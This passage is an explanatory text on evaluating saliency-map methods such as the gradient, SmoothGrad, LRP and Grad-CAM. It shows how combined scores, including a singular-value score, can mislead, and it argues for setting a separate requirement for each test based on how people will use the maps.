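A combined score depends on which measures we count, but the score itself doesn't show that choice. Suppose we rank the first three methods on ResNet-50 by stability, by rank correlation after randomisation and by units of computation, then add the ranks so that the lowest total wins. The gradient (3 + 1 + 1) and SmoothGrad (1 + 2 + 2) tie at 5. We can break the tie by adding a fourth measure, but we learn nothing important about the methods by doing so. If we add average-sensitivity, SmoothGrad wins by 6 to 8. If we instead add running time, which largely repeats the pass count, the gradient should win by 6 to 7.

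More sophisticated scores have similar problems. Maeß and colleagues put the maps for all classes into the columns of a matrix, after scaling each map to sum to 1. They then compute the matrix's singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. A small σ_1 keeps the maps from becoming large and noisy, while several large singular values allow the maps to differ between classes. Their combined score is

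√(σ_1² + σ_2² + …) / σ_1

If every class has the same map, only σ_1 is above zero and the score is 1, the lowest possible value. The score was tested by comparing the settings that ranked best under it on ImageNet with those that ranked best under pixel-flipping, which removes the highest-scoring pixels, and under entropy, which is lower when a map concentrates on fewer pixels.

| Setting | Combined score | Pixel-flipping | Entropy |
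|---|---|---|---|
| γ for LRP | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Noise for SmoothGrad | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The preferred noise levels differ by a factor of ten. A more serious weakness is that a control map can score well without depending on the image. Suppose a method always highlights only the first pixel for the digit 0, only the second for the digit 1, and so on. All ten singular values are then 1, and the score is √10, or 3.16, the highest possible for ten classes. The best real methods reached only 1.18 on handwritten digits.

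Each test should have its own requirement, based on how people will use the maps. A hospital might require that the map change when the last layer is randomized, take less than two seconds to compute, and differ less between two scans of one patient than between scans of different patients. A method that fails any requirement is ruled out, however good its other results are. If several methods remain, the report should show all their results and let the reader choose.

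The report should also state which layer each map explains. In the ResNet-50 table, Grad-CAM has the best figure in every column, so any score built from those columns would rank it first, even for a user who needs to see which pixels the shallow layers responded to. A map of the last block cannot show that.
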